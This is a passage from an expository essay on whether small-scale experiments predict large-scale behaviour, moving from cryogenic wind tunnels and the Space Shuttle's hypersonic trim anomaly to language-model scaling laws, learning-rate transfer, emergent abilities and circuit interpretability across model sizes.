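The dynamic pressure, ½ρV², is proportional to (p/T) × T, so it does not change. The fan power depends on the dynamic pressure times the speed, so it falls to 58%. Kilgore's *The Cryogenic Wind Tunnel for High Reynolds Number Testing* describes the same advantages, and his calculations also allow for the need to keep the gas from turning liquid.

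Cooling the gas was an old idea. Margoulis's 1920 plan called for carbon dioxide at −20 °C, and in 1945 Smelt calculated that far colder air would allow much smaller tunnels with much less power, as Kilgore recounts in *Design Features and Operational Characteristics of the Langley Pilot Transonic Cryogenic Tunnel*. But engineers had no practical way to cool a tunnel of useful size, and they worried about finding materials that would withstand the cold. Cold Facts' *wind tunnels* (2008), a first-hand account, describes how the idea came back in 1971. A group at NASA's Langley laboratory was using magnets instead of struts and wires to hold models in small tunnels, and it wanted higher Reynolds numbers. Michael Goodyer, who was working there at the time, independently suggested cold air or nitrogen.

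Cold tunnels also let engineers separate the effects of Reynolds number and load. In an ordinary pressurised tunnel, raising the pressure increases both the Reynolds number and the load, and a heavily loaded wing bends and twists. Loving had needed extra tests to rule out twist as the cause of the C-141 discrepancy. Kilgore, Adcock and Ray, in *Simulation of Flight Test Conditions in the Langley Pilot Transonic Cryogenic Tunnel*, stress that engineers can vary the temperature independently of pressure and Mach number. Changing only the temperature changes the Reynolds number but not the load.

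NASA then built a large cold tunnel at Langley, the National Transonic Facility, designed for Mach 0.2 to 1.2, pressures of 1 to 9 atmospheres and temperatures of 77 to 350 K. The tunnel's test gas, nitrogen, would condense at 100 K under 9 atmospheres, but not at 110 K. Cooling to 110 K and compressing to 9 atmospheres together raise the Reynolds number about 36-fold. Raising it from the 3 million of the smallest C-141 test to 75 million would take only about 5.4 atmospheres at 100 K, so the load would rise 5.4-fold instead of 25-fold. Elsenaar wrote in 1997 that this tunnel and a similar one in Europe could reproduce the Reynolds numbers of flight.

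### The Shuttle's body flap

The Space Shuttle Orbiter had a crew aboard when it first returned from orbit in April 1981. It had never flown at anything near reentry speed before, so its designers depended on predictions. Those predictions drew on more than 27,000 hours of wind tunnel testing, according to *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle* by Young, Underwood and colleagues.

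The predictions were good over most of the descent. The ratio of lift to drag stayed within the designers' error margins until the Orbiter slowed to near the speed of sound. Below that speed, the ratio was 5 to 10% higher than predicted, mainly because engineers had overestimated the drag from the steps and gaps between the heat-resistant tiles. The centre of pressure, the point where the air's force effectively acts, was also within the margins between Mach 10 and Mach 3. Young and colleagues judged that engineers had predicted the Orbiter's stability and control better than those of most earlier aircraft.

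Above Mach 10, though, the centre of pressure was up to 0.7% of the body's length further forward than predicted. That is only about 9 inches on a 107.5-foot vehicle, but it tipped the nose up. The Orbiter corrected its pitch mainly with the body flap, a panel under the engines at the tail. At nearly Mach 24, the flap had to deflect about 16 degrees, roughly twice as far as engineers had expected.

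### The property of air that the tunnels had not reproduced

Engineers proposed several explanations, including the higher Mach number in flight, friction in the thin upper air and changes in the air at high temperature. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) separated these effects using tests in five tunnels and computer calculations.

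The most important quantity turned out to be the ratio of specific heats, γ. It compares the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure with the heat needed at constant volume, and it is 1.4 for ordinary air. During re-entry a shock in front of the Orbiter heats the air so strongly that its molecules break apart. This takes up energy that would otherwise raise the temperature, and the effective value of γ falls. In the calculations it was about 1.3 just behind the shock and 1.14 near the Orbiter's underside. The change is large in its effects. A very strong shock compresses a gas by a factor of up to

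(γ + 1) / (γ − 1)

which is 6 when γ is 1.4 and about 15 when it is 1.14.

The Orbiter's underside curves upwards over roughly the last fifth of its length, and the air expands as it follows the curve. With a lower γ the air expands further, so the pressure under the tail drops. The air then pushes up less on the tail, and the nose rises. Brauckmann and colleagues calculated the pressure along the underside at Mach 10 with γ at 1.4, then at Mach 24 with the same γ, and then at Mach 24 with chemically reacting air. Raising the Mach number changed the pressure slightly, and including the chemistry changed it much more.

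They confirmed this by testing a scale model about 5 inches long in a tunnel filled with carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas whose γ was about 1.15 in the flow around the model. The table gives the nose-up change in the pitching moment coefficient, which is the pitching moment divided by the product of dynamic pressure, wing area and chord.

| Comparison | Flap at 0° | Flap at 16.3° |
|---|---|---|
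| Calculation: flight conditions minus tunnel conditions | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Tunnel: heavy gas minus air, both at Mach 6 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The first flight had differed from the prediction by about 0.03. Both methods account for nearly all of that difference when the flap is near its position in flight. They disagree more when the flap is at zero, and Brauckmann and colleagues wanted further analysis of how effective the flap was in flight. Separate calculations in *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene, 1994) predicted the flap's deflection to within 10%. Weilmuenster and colleagues also attributed the original prediction's error to hot-gas chemistry.

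NASA's helium tunnel ran at Mach 20 and nearly matched the Mach and Reynolds numbers of flight. But helium's γ is 1.667, further from the flight value than air's 1.4, and the measured pitching moment was too nose-down. The heavy-gas tunnel ran at only Mach 6 but gave nearly the right change in pitching moment.

### An unmatched ratio and an omitted one

The C-141 and Shuttle errors had different causes. Engineers testing the C-141 knew their Reynolds number was too low. They could vary it, see the shock move, and later test the missing range in a better tunnel. In the Shuttle's air tunnels, γ stayed close to 1.4 however much engineers varied the Mach and Reynolds numbers, so no trend in the data could have revealed the effect of γ.

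The Shuttle's error margins had the same weakness. Engineers based the smaller set of margins on how far repeated tests disagreed between tunnels, scale models and test teams. In one comparison near the speed of sound, the pitching moment coefficient varied by about 0.006, a fifth of the error on the first flight. An error that all the tunnels share doesn't add to this variation. For the larger margins, engineers compared tunnel predictions with flight measurements from earlier aircraft. Those measurements stopped below Mach 3, so at higher speeds the engineers usually multiplied the smaller margins by about 1.5.

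A 1974 study had correctly predicted that hot-gas effects would push the Orbiter's nose up. But the computer programs of the time could not handle the Orbiter's full shape, and engineers did not trust the result enough to correct the tunnel data with it. They widened the nose-up error margin instead, but the real centre of pressure still fell well outside it.

The Shuttle's small control thrusters were a harder problem, because engineers did not know which ratio a tunnel test had to match. Their exhaust disturbs the air around the Orbiter, which can produce a rolling force stronger than the thrust and in the opposite direction. Tunnel tests had overestimated this effect for the side-firing thrusters. During the first banked turn of the re-entry, the Orbiter swung up to 4 degrees from side to side, much more than in the simulations. Young and colleagues reported that engineers still did not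 know which ratio to match after four flights.

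## Small training runs used to design large language models

Developers of large language models also have to choose a design before they can test it at full size, because they can usually afford only one training run at that size. The Ling Team at Inclusion AI, a developer of openly released language models, calls its solution a wind tunnel. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the team's technical report, describes a standard set of five networks with 500 million to 8 billion parameters. The team used them to choose design features for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model.

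### The Ling wind tunnel and scaling laws

To judge a proposed feature, the team trains networks of all five sizes with it and compares them with a baseline. The team chooses the other settings, such as the amount of text, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the batch size (the amount of text per step), using rules fitted to nearly a thousand earlier runs. The whole set takes 35% as much computation as one conventional test, which trains a single 16-billion-parameter network on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

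The team compares the networks by their loss, which measures the error in predicting text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and the team averages this over a large sample. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%. The team reports that it can predict a network's final loss to within 0.01, a difference that changes the typical probability by about 1% of its value.

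Such predictions depend on a scaling law, a power law fitted to the loss. If C is the amount of computation used in training, a common form is

L = L∞ + a / C^α

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation can remove, and a and α are fitted constants. On a graph with logarithmic scales, L − L∞ falls along a straight line. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws that held over several orders of magnitude. Doubling a network's parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that slopes can differ between experimental regimes, so a scaling law describes a set of measurements and is not a universal theorem. The power law that Munk and Diehl fitted to the drag of the Sperry Messenger had the same status.

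Testing a change at several model sizes can reveal a trend that a test at one size would miss. In an invented example, a new feature lowers the loss by 0.04 at 500 million parameters, 0.03 at 1 billion, 0.02 at 2 billion and 0.01 at 4 billion. A test at 1 billion alone would favour the feature. If the trend continues, however, the feature will be useless by 8 billion and possibly harmful at a trillion.

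The team checked one of its predictions at intermediate sizes. Most layers in the Ling networks contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, but each token passes through only 8 of them and one shared expert. From tests on more than 300 networks, the team predicted that this design would need about a seventh of the computation of a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token. Two Ling networks matched or beat dense networks that use up to about seven times as many parameters per token. Ling-mini uses 1.4 billion and was compared with dense networks of up to 10 billion, while Ling-flash uses 6.1 billion and was compared with dense networks of up to 40 billion.

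The evidence at full size is less direct. Ling-1T has 125 times as many parameters as the largest network in the wind tunnel, and retraining it without each feature would cost far more than the wind tunnel saves. The extrapolation also assumes that there is no regime change, like the sudden fall in a sphere's drag, between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

### A similarity rule for wide networks

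The learning rate is one of the settings developers most want to carry over from small runs. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and slow if it is too low, and the best rate depends on the network's size. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues found that the best rate shifted about tenfold when they widened a simple image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer. Their remedy, maximal update parametrization, is the closest thing developers have to a similarity rule.

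To see why width matters, take one neuron that receives n inputs x₁ to xₙ, each about 1 in size. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training starts from random weights of about 1/√n. Their signs are random too, so most of the terms cancel, and y is about 1 at any width. Then comes the first training step. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in whichever direction lowers the loss. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to y, its slope with respect to each weight wᵢ is gxᵢ. Each weight therefore moves by η in the direction opposite to the sign of gxᵢ, and the output changes by

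Δy = −η × sign(g) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ −η × sign(g) × n

The terms now all have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the change grows in proportion to the width. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the output by about 0.26 at a width of 256 and by about 4.1 at a width of 4,096, which is four times the size of the output. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width removes this growth. The rate for the wider layer is then 0.001 × 256/4,096, or 0.0000625, and its output again changes by about 0.26.

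The input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, does not add up more terms as the network widens, so it would hardly learn if the learning rate were reduced for the whole network. Maximal update parametrization therefore leaves the input layer's rate unchanged, divides the rates of the middle and output layers by the width, and starts the output layer with smaller weights.

The similarity is more limited than in a wind tunnel, where matching the Reynolds number makes the drag coefficients equal. Two networks under this rule share only their best settings, and the wider one still reaches a lower loss. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the best settings stop changing at a width where further widening still lowers the loss.

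The largest test by Yang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with 6.7 billion parameters. They cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, searched at random for good settings on the small network, and copied them to the large one. The search used 7% as much computation as the full training run. The resulting network did better overall than the published version of the same size and about as well as one twice as large. However, their own comparison network mistakenly used a different form of attention, and numerical failures forced them to train the new network with more precise arithmetic. Settings from a network 168 times smaller therefore worked at full size, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them. A smaller test on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, avoided these complications. Settings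 from a 13-million-parameter network gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Training failed when they copied settings without the rule.

Many developers have since used versions of the method, but later work has questioned why it works. The calculation above assumes that each step lines up closely with the neuron's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues measured this alignment during language-model training in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) and found the assumption held only briefly at the start. One reason is that each real step averages over a large batch of text, so it lines up less well with any one input. Once the alignment weakens, the weights should change by the same fraction per step at every width, so dividing the learning rate by the width makes wide networks change too slowly.

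Weight decay, another common technique, makes up for this. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which eventually balances the growth from training. The fraction by which the weights change per step is then proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay, so it stays the same if a developer doubles the width, halves η and doubles λ. Kosson and colleagues concluded that weight decay, adjusted in this way, is what makes learning rates carry over for most of training. They found that raising the learning rate more gradually at the start could largely replace the one-over-width rule.

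Developers can also fit a trend instead of using a similarity rule. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fits a formula to the best learning rates found for networks of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters lowers the formula's best rate by 14%, and doubling the training text lowers it by 22%. At 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, networks trained at the fitted rate did better on two general-knowledge tests than networks with settings carried over by maximal update parametrization. The Ling team also relied on fitted trends. Ling-1T is four times as wide as Ling-mini, but its learning rate is only 45% lower. The one-over-width rule would have lowered the rate of the middle layers by 75%. The two reductions are not strictly comparable, because the team also quadrupled the batch size.

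### Two scaling laws that disagreed

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a fixed C, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller network on more. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that both exponents were close to 0.5. For a thousandfold increase in computation, the 2020 law multiplies the parameters by 155 and the text by 6.5, while the 2022 law multiplies both by about 32.

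One of the three methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues was to fit the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the results of more than 400 training runs. The second term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text. With C fixed, a 1% increase in N means a 1% decrease in D. The best choice is the point at which the resulting changes in the two penalties cancel:

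αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are nearly equal, N and D have to grow in proportion to keep the two sides equal.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the law at full size. The existing language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. The 2020 formula, extended to Chinchilla's computation, gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters, nearly 12 times the size given by the 2022 law. Developers had followed the earlier advice and trained several very large networks on only about 300 billion tokens.

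Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to its causes. They trained networks of 5 million to 901 million parameters in a setup like the one used in 2020, then corrected the setup one step at a time. The table shows the exponent for the best number of parameters on one of their two collections of text. Kaplan and colleagues first fitted an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after estimating the effect of their large batches.

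| Training setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to that of 2020 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate after warmup, with batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each size | 0.497 |

The three most important corrections address errors that are worst in small runs. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation in the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction, so they underestimated the total computation by about 10% for the larger networks and about 90% for the smallest. Their warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small networks, that was as long as the entire run should have been, so they had to train on extra text to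 get past the warmup. Their batches held about half a million tokens, which left small networks with only a few hundred training steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the learning rate decay during training. Correcting the decay barely changed the exponent, and the results in the last row of the table match their law without any decay.

These errors shrank proportionally as the networks grew, so they made the slope of the curve wrong, and extrapolation increased the mistake. The struts in NACA's variable-density tunnel had a similar effect because they added more drag to thick wings than to thin ones. An error of the same proportion at every network size would have raised or lowered the whole curve without changing its slope.

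### How small an experiment can be

After this dispute, many researchers concluded that experiments on networks with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the problem was poor tuning, not size. They fitted scaling laws to networks of 4 million to 34 million parameters and used the laws to predict the loss of networks with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a law. With 64 they could see one, but it predicted poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law.

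Small networks need this much searching because fewer of their settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random tries would therefore all fall outside that range about 27% of the time for the smaller network, but only about 0.5% for the larger one. A researcher who tries the same number of settings at every size will underestimate how well the small networks can perform, which distorts the trend.

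Lourie and colleagues also found that different ways of counting parameters made little difference, whereas in Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer was enough to change the exponent by more than 0.1. The two results are compatible because Lourie and colleagues were predicting loss, while Porian and colleagues were predicting the best model size. Loss changes slowly near the best size, so a formula can predict loss well and still get the best size wrong.

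Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. Far from the data, the predicted loss is mostly the floor, so comparing two designs there mainly means comparing poor estimates of their floors.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two designs of the transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. Transformers contain normalisation layers that keep the numbers inside them at a steady size. The original 2017 design placed these layers after each main computation. Later designs placed them before it, an arrangement that researchers took nearly three years to settle on. Lourie and colleagues tested both at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, and the later arrangement was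 easier to tune and scaled better over these sizes. But when they let each design have its own floor, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the original design came out ahead. With a shared floor, the later arrangement stayed ahead. They chose the later arrangement because it did better where they had data, which agrees with current practice. The comparison would be stronger evidence for the method if the field had not already known the answer.

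Small runs use little computation, so developers can test many designs. If a developer increases parameters and training text in proportion, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much as more than 60,000 runs at 4 million. More runs at 4 million parameters reduce the noise in results at that size, but they cannot reveal an effect that appears only at 10 billion.

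### Reproducing the failures of large runs

Researchers can study an effect of size in a small network by changing something else that also causes it. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the learning rate in small networks and produced two kinds of training failure that other teams had reported in very large ones.

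The first failure occurs in attention heads, which give each earlier position in the text a score and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much information a head takes from each position. Researchers training a 22-billion-parameter image network had found that the scores could grow until almost all the weight fell on a single position, and training then failed. They fixed this by normalising the two sets of numbers that the head multiplies to get the scores. Wortsman and colleagues saw the same growth in small networks at high learning rates, and the same fix worked. Without the fix, larger networks failed at lower learning rates, so a rate that is safe for a small network can make training fail in a large one.

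In the second failure, the numbers that a network converts into its final probabilities drift to very large negative values. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this in a network of only 2.4 million parameters, and the remedy used in large runs again worked.

Raising the learning rate of a small network serves the same purpose as compressing the air in a small wind tunnel, but no theory of similarity shows that a small network at a high learning rate is equivalent to a large one at a normal rate. The evidence for the comparison is that the same internal quantity grows in both networks and the same remedy stops the growth.

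Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. In their experiments, every run with an attention score above about 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to the highest score at each network size and predicted from it that the next size up would cross this limit at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained that network, which had 4.8 billion parameters, and it failed with a highest score close to the predicted value. There would have been little warning in the loss of the smaller networks, because it stayed normal until the scores became too large. Elsenaar's advice to track the boundary of separated flow on a wing had the same purpose.

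Wortsman and colleagues used the same approach to find a poorly documented problem with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each weight's slope, or gradient, by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. Gradients shrink as networks grow, so an ε that is negligible in small networks can become important in large ones. When a typical gradient is as small as ε, Adam's steps are about half as large as they should be. In a 4.8-billion-parameter network at a high learning rate, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. But the researchers looked mainly at failures that develop slowly, and their results may not apply to the sudden spikes in loss that also occur in large runs.

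### Abilities that appear late and trends that reverse

Even an accurate prediction of loss does not show which tasks a network will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. By this definition, researchers cannot predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

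Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the argument with a score of the form xⁿ. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and a network gets each one right with probability p, its chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, this chance goes from 0.1% to 2.8%, which a test of a few dozen questions might not detect. An equal rise in p, from 0.7 to 0.9, takes the chance to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump on the test. Scoring each token separately would show steady progress.

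Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a smoother score can also improve when the network has learned nothing useful. One of their targets is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each option, so that lower is better. Imagine a test with four options per question, each correct equally often. A network that always gives the first option a probability of 1 scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A network that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores

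0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The score has halved, but neither network can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss and found that some abilities appeared only below a certain loss, even with continuous scores. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also disputes that changing the metric removes every jump, citing modular arithmetic as one exception.

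The metric argument therefore explains some jumps but probably not all of them. A researcher can test whether it explains a particular jump by looking for a quantity that changes steadily in small networks and predicts when large ones will succeed. Even a jump that comes from the metric matters to someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

Trends can also reverse. On some tasks, larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and on others performance falls with size and then recovers. In the second case, anyone who tested only the sizes where performance falls would wrongly predict that it would keep falling. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that irregular trends were common, with as few as 39% of tasks in its data improving predictably. It also found that a regular trend in one experimental setup did not guarantee one in another.

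A developer comparing two designs may not need to predict the networks' abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that networks trained on the same data have about the same abilities once they reach the same loss. If that holds, the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute.

This shortcut fails when the choice is between two sets of training data, because the link between loss and ability changes with the data. Developers then have to compare small networks on the tasks themselves. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used 25 collections of text to test how often small networks, of 60 million to 750 million parameters, ranked pairs of collections in the same order as networks with 1 billion. The rankings agreed more often on tests where the differences between networks' scores were large compared with the random variation in one network's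 score near the end of training. The larger networks in this comparison were only an eighth of the size of the largest in Ling's wind tunnel.

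## Do circuits found in small language models recur in large ones?

Developers use small training runs to predict how well a large network will perform. Interpretability researchers want to know whether the large network works the same way as the small one. That is harder to establish, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Much of the evidence concerns circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation.

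Someone who says that circuit research "scales" may mean that its methods still work on large networks, that large networks use the same algorithms as small ones, or that corresponding parts of small and large networks carry out those algorithms. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### How researchers find a circuit

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers measure how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John". They then run the model on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

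Researchers test attention heads and MLP blocks (groups of neurons that process each position in the text separately). In a method called activation patching, they run the model on the original sentence again but replace one head's output with the output it had on the altered sentence. If the gap between the two names shrinks, the head was carrying information that affects the answer. In another version, called ablation, they replace the output with zero or with its average over many texts.

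Patching one part at a time produces a list of candidates. To check the whole circuit, researchers keep its parts as they are and replace everything else. If m is the gap in scores, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that they have replaced every part. Suppose that the gap is 3 in the whole network, −3 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 5/6, or 83%. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the network's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the connections.

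When researchers disable one part of a network, a later part may compensate, which makes the first look unimportant. Patching every connection separately takes too long in a large network, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which is less accurate.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again, the circuit raises the score of "cars". In general, it completes A B … A with B, whatever A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this:

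1. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "cars" now also holds the information that "vintage" came before.
2. At the second "vintage", the other head gives most of its weight to the position whose stored predecessor matches the current token. That is the position of "cars", and the head copies "cars" into the prediction.

Researchers call the second head an induction head. A network with one layer can't contain this circuit, because a head weights each earlier position by what is stored there, and a previous layer must first store the token that came before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the design so that every head could mix in information about the preceding token. One-layer networks normally gain little from a longer text, but with this change they began to benefit from it.

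"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes the larger claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a network's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. The paper measures this ability as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In networks with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability given to the right token is about 50% higher at the later position. The rise happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the same period in which induction heads formed.

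Olsson and colleagues studied 34 networks, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and graded their own evidence.

| Claim | Small networks with attention only | Small networks with MLP blocks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

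The causal evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, all in small networks. The computation required was one obstacle to doing the same in the full-scale series, which ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Testing every head in the largest of these networks would take about 50,000 times as much computation as in the smallest, because it has 1,600 heads instead of 32 and each test takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

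"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" bases its case for large networks mainly on the same abrupt change during training appearing at every size. It also reports heads in a 13-billion-parameter network that copied random sequences and, in ordinary text, matched words with their translations. But it warns that extrapolating over such a range requires caution. Large networks have more heads, so other circuits that small networks have no room for could form at the same time and contribute more to in-context learning than the copying heads do.

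### Later tests of induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled induction heads in two larger open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have 8 and 20 billion parameters. In one task, the model was given ten labelled examples and had to classify a new string of letters by whether it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H". Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Disabling the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads, reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%.

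*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) argues that experiments that disable induction heads also disable some function-vector heads, so these experiments may not provide the causal evidence that Olsson and colleagues lacked. Function-vector heads carry a compact code for the task that the examples illustrate. Adding this code to a network given only scrambled examples can make it perform the task. The two types of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 networks that Yin and Steinhardt studied, no head was in the top 2% for both. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, so disabling many heads with high induction scores will disable some function-vector heads too.

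Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples each. In the smallest network, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally. In networks with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, but disabling function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal. The importance of a part can also depend on scale in wind tunnel tests, as it did for the small fittings on the Sperry Messenger.

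The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement than size does. On the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in networks above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as networks grew. Their claim therefore holds up better for that loss difference than for learning a task from examples, which is what many readers took "in-context learning" to mean.

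The length of training may have mattered too. In the networks for which Yin and Steinhardt had intermediate versions, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens and function-vector heads after about 34 billion. Many of the function-vector heads started as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues trained their small networks on only about 10 billion tokens, so training may have ended before function-vector heads could develop.

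In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads in place and only stopped them from giving weight to tokens that had followed ones similar to the current token. Accuracy on the letter task fell to 65.3%, almost as low as when they disabled the heads. So the induction pattern itself mattered in Llama-3-8B, though some of the heads that use it may also be function-vector heads.

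### The method at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used the standard methods to study how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter network that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their scaling law. When the networks had to give the letter, Chinchilla got 68% right, while a 7-billion-parameter network from the same family got 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller network got 32% right when the researchers instead compared its scores for the full text of each answer. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but no way to turn an answer into a letter, so a researcher who studied only that network would not have found this circuit.

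Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, less than 1% of these parts, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then took the outputs of these 45 parts from a question with one correct letter and inserted them into a run on a question with another, which recovered most of the network's accuracy on the first question.

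The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, and the correct-letter heads use it to pick out the matching label and raise its score. Information can only move forwards through the text, and each label comes before its answer, so the heads can't match a label by the content of its answer. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that they instead match a feature such as "third item in a list".

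To test this guess, the researchers simplified the heads. A head weights different parts of the text by comparing lists of numbers, and they could reduce this comparison to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The four labels sat roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, the shape that keeps four points equally far apart in three dimensions. The simplified heads also worked when the researchers changed the punctuation between answers. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads appear to combine a partly general representation of position in a list with something specific to the usual letters.

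The search for important parts therefore worked at this size, but the explanation of what they do was incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues also had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller total effect once their influence on later parts was counted.

Most circuit studies still use networks of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). One reason is the human work involved, which language models are starting to do. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the parts of a circuit into meaningful groups, a step that people usually do by hand. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate fact, it found the group for that fact in 97 of 100 cases.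 They also used it to label 1,000 circuits from Wikipedia text. Automated labeling makes large surveys more practical, but someone still has to test whether the labels are right.

### The algorithm across sizes and stages of training

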